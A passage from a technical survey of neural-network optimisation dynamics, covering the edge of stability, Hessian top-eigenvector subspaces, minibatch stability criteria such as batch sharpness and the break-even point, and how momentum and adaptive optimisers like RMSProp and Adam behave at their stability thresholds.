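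They also compared the rival models on three small networks, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and the squared error. Each comparison began shortly before the run reached the edge of stability. All the models designed for the edge stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the oscillation than gradient flow did. On the fully connected and convolutional networks, the rod flow was three to four times closer than the next best model. On a Vision Transformer, the distances for these models were within a factor of two of one another, and the central flow was slightly closer than the rest.

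Prediction errors grew with the number of unstable directions. In a longer run of the fully connected network, they rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, then doubled when a third did. Berthier had judged two months earlier that modelling the cycles added little accuracy, because the modelled cycles often had the wrong size or timing. That judgement was based on the first version of the rod flow and may be too harsh for the corrected one. The central flow is still the simplest model for reasoning about where training goes over thousands of steps.

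Regis and Chewi also derive central flows for momentum methods and for Adam, an adaptive optimiser, which the original work lacked. For Polyak momentum, the equation adds the same curvature penalty to every gradient, and the boundary lies at the threshold for momentum instead of 2/η. These flows apply only to full-batch training, and no one has proved that they stay close to the discrete iterates. The closest rigorous result is still Damian and colleagues' theorem for a single unstable eigenvalue, which covers a time comparable to one cycle.

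## What the sharpest directions encode

At the edge of stability, the weights oscillate along the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. These directions depend on the training data as well as the network, and in classification there is often about one large eigenvalue per class. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, tested whether this number comes from the images or the labels. When they relabelled the ten handwritten digits of MNIST as even or odd, a small network had two large eigenvalues instead of ten. When they shuffled the original labels at random, it still had ten. The images were the same throughout, so the number of label categories must affect the count, whether or not the labels fit the images.

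The Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian may explain why there are about as many large eigenvalues as classes. In a linear model with C outputs trained with squared error, each output has its own weights, and the curvature with respect to those weights is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. This average is the same for every output, so each of its eigenvalues appears C times in the Hessian. If the inputs have a large component in common, as the non-negative activations of ReLU units do, one eigenvalue of the average is far larger than the rest, and the Hessian has C large eigenvalues. With cross-entropy, the same reasoning gives C − 1, because adding the same number to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The measurements do not settle whether C or C − 1 fits better.

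This reasoning applies directly only to the last layer, but in Gur-Ari and colleagues' network the top eigenvector involved every layer. Its entries for the last layer were only about four times as large as typical entries for the first.

Singh and colleagues show how the eigenvalues of linear networks depend on the class proportions. Let aᵢ be the share of the examples in class i. For a two-layer network with balanced layers and inputs that have variance 1 in every direction, their formulas give an eigenvalue of

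√aᵢ + √aⱼ

for every pair of classes i and j once the network fits the labels. With ten equally common classes, all 100 of these eigenvalues are 0.63. If one class makes up half the data, the sharpness rises to 1.41. A hundred equal eigenvalues do not match the ten in real networks, so the usual count seems to depend on uneven inputs.

Doubling every label doubles the eigenvalues in this formula. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* finds a similar effect in its own model, where larger labels can cause sharpening and smaller ones flattening from the same initial weights.

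### Whether learning happens in the top subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient lies along the top eigenvectors. They trained a network on minibatches of MNIST but computed the gradient for these measurements over the whole training set. Before training, the top 20 eigenvectors accounted for 20% of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the top ten accounted for 93% and the next ten for 1%. The subspace spanned by the top ten changed little after about 100 steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it.

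To first order, a gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖². Gur-Ari and colleagues argued that a step using only the gradient's component along the top Hessian eigenvectors should lower it by almost as much, so learning may happen mostly in the tiny subspace those eigenvectors span. They did not train a network this way, and they warned that doing so could alter the later course of training.

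Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) ran that experiment in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a Transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Once the gradient's component in the top subspace averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued each run in three ways: with ordinary SGD, with only the part of each update inside the top subspace, and with only the part outside it. They recomputed the subspace at every step of the restricted runs.

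When Song and colleagues kept only the top component of each update, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly, but when they removed that component, the loss fell as well as it did under ordinary SGD. The convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy when they made this change, so this was not an effect of the end of training. Because they changed the updates themselves, the experiment shows causally that the top component was neither sufficient nor necessary for further progress in these networks.

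If the top component has 95% of the gradient's length, the perpendicular remainder has 31%, not 5%. In *DOME*, Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2025) also found that removing a similar subspace had little effect on training. They estimated the subspace from the covariance of minibatch gradients, which avoids computing the Hessian.

### Why the large component makes no progress

Sampling noise explains most of the alignment when the step size is small. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the top component's share of the gradient quickly fell to nearly zero, and it rose to nearly one when they made the opposite switch. Yet the two methods followed similar paths through weight space.

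A two-weight example from the same paper shows how this can happen. The full loss is ½(1000x² + y²), and each minibatch adds or subtracts 100xy at random. At η = 0.0001, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and then shifts it by 0.01y in a random direction. So x keeps fluctuating around zero, with a typical size of 0.023y. At y = 0.5, the slope of the full loss is typically about 11 along x, compared with 0.5 along y.

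At that point, the pull towards x = 0 lowers the loss by 0.0125 per step on average, and the random shift raises it by the same amount. Movement along y lowers the loss by only 0.000025 per step, but nothing reverses it. Almost the whole gradient can therefore lie along x while all lasting progress comes from movement along y. Gur-Ari and colleagues include the pull towards x = 0 in their argument but not the random shift. Without noise, moving only along x would lower the loss until the weights reached the valley floor, and then the loss would stop falling.

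*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives a range of step sizes in which updates in the top subspace raise the loss while updates outside it lower the loss. Such a range exists for almost any incomplete alignment if the large eigenvalues are far enough above the rest.

At the edge of stability, the oscillation has the same effect without sampling noise. Song and colleagues trained a fully connected network with full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1. When the sharpness reached 2/η, the top component's share of the gradient rose to nearly one. Keeping only this component in the updates again stopped progress, and removing it did not worsen the training loss.

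Momentum adds up steps that keep their direction and partly cancels steps that alternate. At β = 0.9, a steady gradient moves the weights ten times as far as in plain gradient descent, while one that flips sign at every step moves them 0.53 times as far. In a Transformer trained with η = 0.01, Song and colleagues measured an average effective step size of 0.083 outside the top subspace and 0.007 within it.

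The top component still influences training, because oscillation affects the sharpness. In experiments by Song and colleagues, updates restricted to the top subspace lowered the sharpness, while updates outside it raised it faster than ordinary SGD did. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* likewise argues that the top subspace helps explain changes in sharpness but not the fall in the loss.

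Training could still work in some other small subspace. Song and colleagues cite work in which a ResNet-8 trained within 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. Those dimensions came from the path of an earlier training run, so they were likely to include the directions in which training made lasting progress. In the two-weight example, the same method would pick out y, while the top eigenvector is x.

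### Groups of examples with opposing signals

A small group of examples can strongly influence the top eigenvectors. Along a direction u, example i adds ℓ′(fᵢ)(∇fᵢ·u)/n to the slope of the loss and ℓ″(fᵢ)(∇fᵢ·u)²/n to its Gauss-Newton curvature. If two groups share a strong feature but have different labels, their contributions to the slope can cancel, but their contributions to the curvature add up because they are positive.

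In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) looked for such groups while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. They recorded the loss on every training image, picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen most in the latest step, and sorted these into groups by eye.

One pair of groups consists of images of planes and images of other objects, all against a blue sky. A step that strengthens the link between sky and the label "plane" lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other objects. The next step does the reverse. As the valley sharpens, these swings grow, but they barely affect the average loss at first because few images belong to either group. Eventually, the overall loss spikes. Either the network then relies less on the sky, which flattens the valley, or the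 weights jump to another region. Cars and trucks form a similar pair because both have wheels and headlights. In text, one such pair consists of passages where "the" follows a colon and passages where a new line does.

Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this account with an artificial image, a plain block of sky colour. As predicted, the ResNet's probability of "plane" for this image began to swing from step to step. The real images in the groups also had much more curvature along the top eigenvector than random training images. Both findings are observational. The large swings in loss on the real images are even weaker evidence, because Rosenfeld and Risteski selected them for that behaviour.

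Comparing step sizes gives causal evidence about the effect of the oscillation. In a VGG-11 trained with very small steps, the internal response to opposing features kept growing. With larger steps, the response slowly shrank after training reached the edge of stability. This suggests that oscillation reduces reliance on such features, but it does not show that the groups cause the edge of stability. Testing that would require removing or changing the groups and retraining the network.

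A proof for a two-layer linear network shows that strong opposing signals can produce both an early dip in sharpness and later progressive sharpening. The idea is hard to test in real networks because Rosenfeld and Risteski do not define an opposing group exactly. They found the same alternation in a small network fitting a smooth polynomial, where the data have no obvious outliers.

### Unequal effects of the edge

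*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* reports a direct test of which examples benefit from training at the edge. The researchers trained a fully connected network with the squared error to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they split the run in two. One branch kept η = 0.01 and stayed at the edge. The other halved η, which doubled the threshold and made training stable until the sharpness caught up. They compared the branches at equal values of η times the number of steps, using the median of five random starts and four groups of 50 images:

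| Group | Images | Learning at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Close to the average image of their class | Slower |
| Boundary points | Nearest neighbours split about evenly between the classes | Slower |
| Input-outliers | Inliers shifted away from the other class by three times the difference between the class averages | Faster |
| Output-outliers | Inliers with the wrong label | Faster |

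The sharpness penalty in the central flow helps a group of training examples if lowering the sharpness also lowers that group's loss. But the penalty slows progress on the training set as a whole, so if it helps one group, it must slow progress on others.

The researchers used alignment between a group's gradient and the top eigenvector as a stand-in for this effect. To test it, they shifted the input-outliers by the same distance in random directions. The outliers' gradients no longer reinforced one another, their influence on the top direction fell about tenfold, and most of their advantage disappeared. In a second test, the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, whose gradients shrink as predictions become confident. The advantage then moved to the wrongly labelled images, which still had large gradients.

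These tests are causal, but they use artificial outliers, some with pixel values outside the valid range. The evidence for natural images is correlational. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the top eigenvector was −0.11 before the edge and 0.39 at the edge, and turned negative later in training.

The advantage of input-outliers also weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images, they learned faster at the edge of stability when there were two or three classes, but with five or ten, every tracked group learned faster after training left the edge. With more classes, several sharp directions compete, so alignment with a single eigenvector predicts less.

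### How the top eigenvector moves

The optimiser also affects how stable the sharpest direction is during training. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) reports experiments on small fully connected networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST for 100,000 minibatch steps. With SGD, the top Hessian eigenvector moved more slowly as training went on. With Adam, it kept changing until it differed from its earlier direction almost as much as the top eigenvectors of two randomly initialised networks differ from each other. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a variant of SGD that seeks flat regions, fell in between.

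They also measured how many weights the eigenvector involves by summing the fourth powers of its entries. For a unit vector spread evenly over m weights, this sum is 1/m. The sum fell towards 0.00001 with SGD, which corresponds to nearly all the weights, but was about 0.1 with Adam, or roughly ten weights. Both differences held across most step sizes and batch sizes but not in full-batch training.

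The experiments changed the optimiser directly, so they show that this choice affects the eigenvector. Marjankowska and colleagues suggest that SGD's direction is more stable because its updates align more closely with the top eigenvectors, but their evidence for this is only correlational. They also tracked individual eigenvectors, which can rotate or change order while the subspace they span stays almost the same.

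## Minibatch training and its own stability limit

Under SGD, the sharpness usually levels off below the full-batch level of about 2/η, and it settles lower with smaller batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* reports this for a convolutional network trained with the squared error on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. The sharpness settled at about 202 with the full batch and at about 131 with batches of 50.

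At a sharpness of 131, full-batch gradient descent would be stable even with a step size 50% larger, so the threshold of 200 cannot be stopping the sharpness from rising. Either small batches weaken progressive sharpening, or minibatch training has a stability limit that the sharpness does not measure.

### The break-even point

Jastrzębski and co-workers studied this dependence before anyone had described the full-batch edge of stability. In 2019 they reported that the early rise in sharpness under SGD ends sooner with larger steps or smaller batches. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a mechanism. Their model looks only along the top eigenvector and assumes that every example's loss is a parabola there, with its own curvature but a shared minimum. Let λ be the mean of these curvatures, which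 is the sharpness, and s² their variance. With N examples and batch size B, SGD is stable in this direction if

(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1

The left side is the average factor by which one step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum. Its first term comes from the mean curvature, and its second from the variation in curvature between minibatches. The second term vanishes with the full batch, which gives the limit λ = 2/η, and smaller batches lower that limit.

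The break-even point is the moment when the left side first reaches 1. Jastrzębski and colleagues assume that sharpness rises while training is stable and falls when it is not, so in their model it never exceeds its value at the break-even point. They conjectured that in real networks, too, larger steps and smaller batches lower both the highest sharpness reached during training and the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance, a matrix that measures how much gradients vary between examples. They also conjectured that the smaller eigenvalues of the Hessian and the gradient covariance fall less, which would make both spectra less uneven.

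In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the peak sharpness from 211 to 26 and the peak eigenvalue of the gradient covariance from 3.30 to 0.68. The peaks came early, at about 60% training accuracy. A larger step size also lowered the peak eigenvalue of the gradient covariance in a ResNet-32, a recurrent network trained on film reviews, the language model BERT and a DenseNet on ImageNet.

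These experiments support the predicted direction of the effect but do not show where the limit lies. Evaluating their stability condition in a network would have taken too much computation, so Jastrzębski and colleagues instead checked whether steps lowered the loss. The sharpness peaks of 211 and 26 are slightly above 2/η, which should be impossible under the model. The researchers estimated the sharpness from about 5% of the training images, so sampling error may explain the excess.

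### Oscillation from noise and from curvature

Oscillation is a poor sign of instability in SGD, because noise keeps the weights moving even when the curvature is low. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) illustrates this with one weight x and two examples, whose losses are essentially ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². Both have curvature 1. At batch size one, each step takes x to (1 − η)x and then adds or subtracts η at random. The weight never settles, and x² averages η/(2 − η) in the long run. Raising η from 0.1 to 0.2 increases this average from 0.053 to 0.111, but it does not keep growing. The motion becomes unstable only when η reaches 2.

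A measured value of 2/η is not proof of instability either. One such measure is the average of g_BᵀHg_B over minibatches divided by ‖∇L‖², where g_B is the minibatch gradient and H the full-batch Hessian. In this example, the ratio of the long-run averages is exactly 2/η, which is 20 at η = 0.1, although the curvature is 1. Andreyev and Beneventano show that the ratio is close to 2/η whenever SGD oscillates steadily around a minimum. They credit Lee and Jang with finding in 2023 that it stays near 2/η for most of a network's training. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* likewise describes Lee and Jang's own measure, interaction-aware sharpness, as marking the onset of oscillation. Such a measure can show that the weights are oscillating, but not whether curvature is the cause.

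Changing the step size or batch size during a run can distinguish the two causes of oscillation. If the oscillation comes only from noise, a larger step or a smaller batch makes it somewhat larger, and it settles again. If curvature has reached its limit, the same change causes a catapult, a short burst of rising loss that ends in a flatter region. A smaller step or a larger batch should let the curvature rise again.

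### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano looked for a measure that predicts when catapults occur. Let H_B be the Hessian of a minibatch's loss. They define

batch sharpness = E[g_BᵀH_Bg_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

where E averages over minibatches. This is the expected curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, with more weight on minibatches whose gradients are long. To second order, a step changes the loss of its own minibatch by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B. On average, therefore, a step lowers the loss of the minibatch that produced it exactly when batch sharpness is below 2/η.

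They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the squared error and a range of step and batch sizes. They also tested SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and a subset of 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, whatever the batch size. The sharpness stopped rising at the same time, but at a lower level. Occasionally, several unusually sharp minibatches in a row set off a catapult, after which batch sharpness climbed back to 2/η.

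The mid-run changes are stronger evidence than the plateau. When Andreyev and Beneventano reduced the batch size, a catapult followed. The full-batch criterion does not predict this, because the full-batch loss and its Hessian stayed the same and the sharpness was below 2/η both before and after. Changes made before batch sharpness had reached 2/η caused no catapult, even though the weights were already oscillating. A larger batch or a smaller step restarted progressive sharpening.

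Batch sharpness does not predict where the sharpness itself will settle. When the step size was cut during training, the sharpness levelled off lower than in a run that had used the smaller step from the start, so its level depends on the earlier path. The gap between the sharpness and 2/η also did not follow a power law in the batch size. All these experiments trained image classifiers with the squared error, mostly at fixed step sizes.

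### An example with two curvatures

A loss with one weight and two examples shows how batch sharpness differs from the mean-square criterion behind the break-even point. The examples have losses ½x² and (9/2)x², with curvatures 1 and 9. Both losses are smallest at x = 0, so the gradient noise vanishes there and only curvature can make the weight diverge. The full-batch curvature is 5, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for step sizes up to 0.4.

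The gradient of an example with curvature h is hx, so batch sharpness is the mean of h³ divided by the mean of h². At batch size one, that is

(1 + 729)/(1 + 81) ≈ 8.9

A minibatch of two examples, drawn with replacement, has curvature 1, 5 or 9 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Batch sharpness is then 245/33 ≈ 7.4, and it approaches 5 as the batch grows.

The mean-square criterion requires that the average of x² does not grow. One step multiplies x² by (1 − ηh)², so 2/η must be at least the mean of h² divided by the mean of h. This ratio is 41/5 = 8.2 at batch size one and 6.6 at batch size two. The condition of Jastrzębski and colleagues, with λ = 5 and s² = 16, also gives 8.2 at batch size one.

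At batch size one, the two criteria and the behaviour of a typical run compare as follows:

| η | 2/η | Loss of the step's own minibatch, on average | Average of x² per step | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 9.1 | Falls | Shrinks by 22% | Converges |
| 0.23 | 8.7 | Rises | Shrinks by 13% | Converges |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | Rises | Grows by 6% | Converges |
| 0.27 | 7.4 | Rises | Grows by 29% | Diverges |

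At η = 0.25, a step on the flat example multiplies x by 0.75 and a step on the sharp one by −1.25. One step of each shrinks |x| by about 6%, so a typical run converges. The average of x² across runs still grows, because a few runs draw the sharp example many times in a row and move very far from zero. In a network, moving that far could take the weights out of the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

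At η = 0.23, batch sharpness is above 2/η but the average of x² still shrinks, so crossing this threshold does not by itself imply divergence. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that minibatch gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than cη, for some unspecified constant c, but no single value of c can work for every loss. Multiplying both curvatures by 100 and dividing η by 100 leaves the motion of x unchanged, yet it makes the excess over 2/η 100 times larger and cη 100 times smaller. The guarantee about the minibatch's own loss is safer.

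Some later papers, including *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, instead define batch sharpness as the equally weighted average of g_BᵀH_Bg_B/‖g_B‖² over minibatches. In this example, that average is 5 at every batch size, so it does not reflect the effect of sampling. Measurements made with the two definitions are therefore not strictly comparable.

### Stability with many weights

Since Wu, Ma and E's analysis of 2018, several groups have extended the mean-square criterion to many weights. With d weights, the criterion includes the average product of every pair of displacements, which requires a matrix with d² rows and columns, far too large to compute for a network. These analyses also don't explain how training becomes unstable. The minibatch Hessians can reach the stability boundary in many ways, and progressive sharpening determines which one occurs.

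Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, make the problem more manageable by following the prediction errors instead of the weights. They approximate the network by a linear model trained with the squared error. Let λₖ be the eigenvalues of its neural tangent kernel divided by the number of examples. They derive a number K, the noise kernel norm, which is zero for the full batch and reaches 1 when sampling noise makes the average squared error unstable. For large datasets,

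K ≈ (η/B) Σₖ λₖ/(2 − ηλₖ)

When every ηλₖ is small, K is about η/(2B) times the sum of the eigenvalues. At batch size one, that sum must then stay below roughly 2/η. Many moderate eigenvalues can therefore make training unstable even if the largest is far below the full-batch threshold. With B = 10, ten eigenvalues of 1/η bring K to 1.

In the two-example loss, K is 4.1η at batch size one, so K = 1 gives the same limit of 8.2 as the mean-square criterion.

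Agarwala and Pennington trained a fully connected network on 2,500 MNIST digits. At batch size one and medium step sizes, K rose above 1, then fell below it and stayed there, without the repeated crossings seen at the full-batch edge of stability. K ended between 0.7 and 0.9 over a wide range of step sizes. This need not contradict the finding that batch sharpness hovers at its threshold, since in the two-example loss, batch sharpness equals 2/η when K is 0.92.

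The lowest training losses came from runs that ended with K between 0.6 and 0.8, so the best step size was somewhat below the limit. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum and a decreasing step size, the runs with the lowest test errors had a median K between 0.4 and 0.8. Agarwala and Pennington attribute this to sampling noise, which near K = 1 slows convergence in every direction, whereas at the full-batch edge only one direction converges slowly. With cross-entropy loss, their estimate of K captured only some aspects of training.

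They also propose that small batches weaken progressive sharpening itself, an effect they call conservative sharpening. In a randomly generated second-order regression model, small batches made the largest eigenvalue rise faster at first but level off sooner, and the suppression was stronger for larger eigenvalues. Conservative sharpening could help keep the sharpness below 2/η without any instability, but it does not explain why a smaller batch causes a catapult in the middle of a run.

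### The stochastic sharpness gap

*SGD at the Edge of Stability*, from April 2026, derives the gap between the sharpness S and 2/η from self-stabilisation. In the full-batch equations, the sharpness stays level only if q² averages 2α/β, where q is the displacement along the top eigenvector, α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and β = ‖∇S‖². The same condition holds with noise.

With minibatches, however, noise also feeds the oscillation. If the minibatch gradient has variance ν along the top eigenvector, each step adds η²ν to the average of q². For the average to stay at 2α/β, the curvature has to shrink the oscillation slightly at each step, which requires a sharpness below 2/η. Writing d for the sharpness minus 2/η, the balance is

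(1 + ηd)²(2α/β) + η²ν = 2α/β

and for small ηd the gap is

−d ≈ ηβν/(4α)

Since ν is roughly proportional to 1/B, halving the batch size should double the gap if α and β stay the same. The derivation assumes that the oscillation reaches a steady state and that α, β and the Hessian hardly change in the meantime.

The paper tests the formula on a small tanh network with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and η = 0.01. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap below the full-batch level scaled as B^−1.27, compared with the predicted B^−1. That is fairly close for one network, but Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law across several networks.

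The formula's prediction for the size of the gap remains untested, because the measured α was often negative. The paper attributes the negative values to measuring at the oscillating weights instead of on the smoother path that the theory describes. With batches of 200, the gap was also larger at η = 0.005 (4.3) than at η = 0.02 (2.3), so α, β or ν must change considerably with the step size. The formula gives a plausible reason for the gap but cannot yet predict how large it will be.

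Two further results limit its scope. At batch size 100, the measured batch sharpness was about 183, below the 200 it was predicted to approach. With cross-entropy loss, the convolutional network never reached an edge of stability. Its sharpness peaked at around 95 and then fell to about 15, with little difference between batch sizes.

### Momentum with minibatches

In full-batch training, Polyak momentum raises the stability threshold to 2(1 + β)/η, where β is now the fraction of the previous step that momentum retains. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that momentum instead lowers the level at which batch sharpness settles when batches are small. Batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η with small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η with large ones. At η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, these levels are 40 and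 760, compared with 400 without momentum. With Nesterov momentum, batch sharpness settled at the same level for small batches and approached the full-batch Nesterov threshold for large ones.

On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, "small" meant batches of up to about 16. The level rose gradually over a wide range of batch sizes, many of them common, between the two extremes.

For one weight, their analysis gives an exact mean-square limit. If minibatch curvatures have mean a and variance σ², the largest stable step size satisfies

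1/η = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β))

Momentum reduces the first term, which comes from the mean curvature, but increases the second, which comes from sampling. When the sampling term dominates, adding momentum acts like increasing the step size from η to η/(1 − β). In the two-example loss, momentum with β = 0.9 raises the largest stable step from 0.4 to 0.76 for the full batch but lowers it from 0.244 to 0.058 at batch size one. When examples are sampled with replacement, σ² is 16/B, so momentum lowers the largest stable step for batches of up to 12 and raises it for larger ones.

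Changing the hyperparameters during training again supports the claim that these levels are stability limits. Andreyev and colleagues trained a fully connected network with batches of 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, then raised β to 0.95, raised η to 0.0067 or reduced the batch size. Each change caused a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled at a new level.

At batch size 4, SGD with momentum (η = 0.001, β = 0.9) reached about the same sharpness as plain SGD with η = 0.01, but the two methods followed different paths through weight space. Matching η/(1 − β) therefore matches their stability limits without making them equivalent. No theorem yet connects batch sharpness directly to instability under momentum, and the experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with networks no larger than a ResNet-18.

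### Minibatch noise as added noise

Many theories treat SGD as full-batch gradient descent, or gradient flow, with random noise added. Whether such a model has the right stability limit depends on how the noise changes with the weights. In the two-example loss at batch size one, the minibatch gradient differs from the full gradient by 4x in either direction, so its variance is 16x². The mean-square limits of different models are:

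| Model | Largest stable η |
|---|---|
| SGD with batch size one | 0.244 |
| Gradient descent plus noise of variance 16x² | 0.244 |
| Gradient descent plus noise of fixed variance | 0.4 |
| Stochastic differential equation with noise of variance 16x² | 0.625 |
| Stochastic differential equation with noise of fixed variance | No limit |

Adding noise of fixed variance enlarges the oscillation but leaves the full-batch limit of 0.4 unchanged. Noise that grows with x gives the correct mean-square limit if the steps stay discrete. The stochastic differential equation gives too high a limit even with the correct variance, because it leaves out the overshooting caused by finite steps. A model that matches only the variance may not reproduce batch sharpness, which in this example depends on the third power of the curvature.

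Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at batch size 16 with several noisy versions of full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness settled well below 2/η, as it did with SGD, when they gave the training examples random weights at each step, which preserves the differences between minibatch Hessians. It did not settle that low when they instead added Gaussian noise to the gradient, either equally strong in every direction or matched to the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance. They conclude that gradient noise alone leaves the limit on the sharpness at 2/η.

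This conclusion is in tension with the formula for the sharpness gap, which treats minibatch noise as added to the full-batch gradient and ignores differences between minibatch Hessians. The experiment does not refute the formula, because the added noise may have had much less variance along the top eigenvector than minibatch noise does. A more direct test would add noise that is independent of the displacement q and has the same variance ν along that eigenvector as minibatch noise. The formula predicts the same gap as under SGD, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano's account predicts that the sharpness will rise to 2/η.

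## Adaptive optimisers and Muon

SGD multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same step size η, so the sharpest direction limits how far the weights can move along all the others. Adaptive optimisers give each weight its own step size and adjust it during training. RMSProp does this with a running average v of each weight's squared gradient g²:

vₜ₊₁ = β₂vₜ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²,  wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ/√vₜ₊₁

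A weight with large recent gradients therefore gets a smaller step size. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers in deep learning, adds momentum. It replaces gₜ in the second formula with m, a running average of past gradients that keeps a fraction β₁ of its old value at each step. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. In practice, both methods add a tiny constant ε to √v to avoid dividing by zero.

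### Preconditioned sharpness

When β₂ is close to 1, v changes slowly, and over a few steps one can treat it as fixed. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the values √v on its diagonal. An RMSProp step is then w − ηD⁻¹∇L(w), and D is the preconditioner. Now measure the weights in new units, w̃ = D^(1/2)w. By the chain rule, the gradient in these units is D^(−1/2)∇L, and multiplying the RMSProp step by D^(1/2) gives

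w̃ₜ₊₁ = w̃ₜ − ηD^(−1/2)∇L

This is plain gradient descent in the new units, where the Hessian is D^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2). The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the preconditioned sharpness, and RMSProp's stability threshold for it is 2/η. For example, on the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, √v values of 20 and 1 would make both rescaled curvatures 1, and the sharp direction would no longer slow progress along the flat one.

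Momentum changes Adam's threshold. Along an eigenvector with rescaled curvature a, the error e and the averaged gradient m obey

mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)aeₜ,  eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − ηmₜ₊₁

As with Polyak momentum, one finds the threshold by setting each quantity to minus its previous value. The first equation then gives mₜ₊₁ = aeₜ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), and the second requires ηmₜ₊₁ = 2eₜ. The threshold is therefore

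a = (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

At β₁ = 0.9, this threshold is 38/η. That is ten times the 3.8/η threshold for Polyak momentum, because Adam averages past gradients whereas Polyak's method adds them up.

In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that the preconditioned sharpness typically settles at this threshold in full-batch training. They saw similar effects with minibatches, especially large ones.

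Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot stay in regions where the plain sharpness is far above 2/η. An adaptive optimiser can, because a larger v can offset higher curvature. If every curvature doubles and every v quadruples, the preconditioned sharpness stays the same. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that adaptive methods at the edge of stability can keep moving into sharper regions in this way.

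### Feedback through the gradients

Adapting v is enough to bring an optimiser to the edge, even on a quadratic loss, where the curvature is constant. If a single weight has curvature a and RMSProp makes it jump between q and −q, the gradient has size aq at every step, so √v settles at aq and each step has length η. The jump has length 2q, so q = η/2. The rescaled curvature a/√v is then a/(aq) = 2/η, which is exactly the threshold, whatever the value of a.

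Departures from this state tend to correct themselves. When the rescaled curvature is below the threshold, the oscillation shrinks, so v falls and the rescaled curvature rises. When it is above, the oscillation grows, and v rises until the rescaled curvature falls back to the threshold. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) proves this for RMSProp on losses that curve in a single direction, with explicit bounds on how long a run can stay on either side of the threshold. For Adam at its usual settings, the paper proves that the rescaled curvature cannot remain below about 99.5% of the threshold if ε is small enough. The correction from above is less reliable, because momentum can shrink the oscillation while the curvature is still too high.

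In a neural network, this feedback works alongside progressive sharpening and self-stabilisation. Cohen and colleagues note that RMSProp often reaches the edge of stability sooner than gradient descent, and over a wider range of step sizes, because shrinking gradients also raise the preconditioned sharpness.

However, when Fong and Yang trained a ResNet with batch normalisation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the preconditioned sharpness could remain well above its threshold, particularly without momentum. The rescaled curvature along the preconditioned gradient, which they call the active curvature, stayed close to the threshold for most of training. The two measures can differ, for example, when a weight's gradient is always zero. Its v decays towards zero, so its rescaled curvature rises to a limit set by ε, but the weight never moves and cannot make training unstable.

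Near the threshold, successive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang observed these reversals in several architectures, including the language model GPT-2 medium. Averaging the weights over recent steps smoothed the loss curve and often lowered the loss, as expected if much of the gradient only moves the weights back and forth.

### How RMSProp chooses its steps

The central flow, which follows the path averaged over these oscillations, shows what RMSProp's step sizes adapt to. Cohen and colleagues begin with a simplified version that has one step size for all weights. It keeps a running average ν of the squared gradient norm and takes steps of size η/√ν. At the edge of stability, ηS/√ν = 2, where S is the plain sharpness, so

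η/√ν = 2/S

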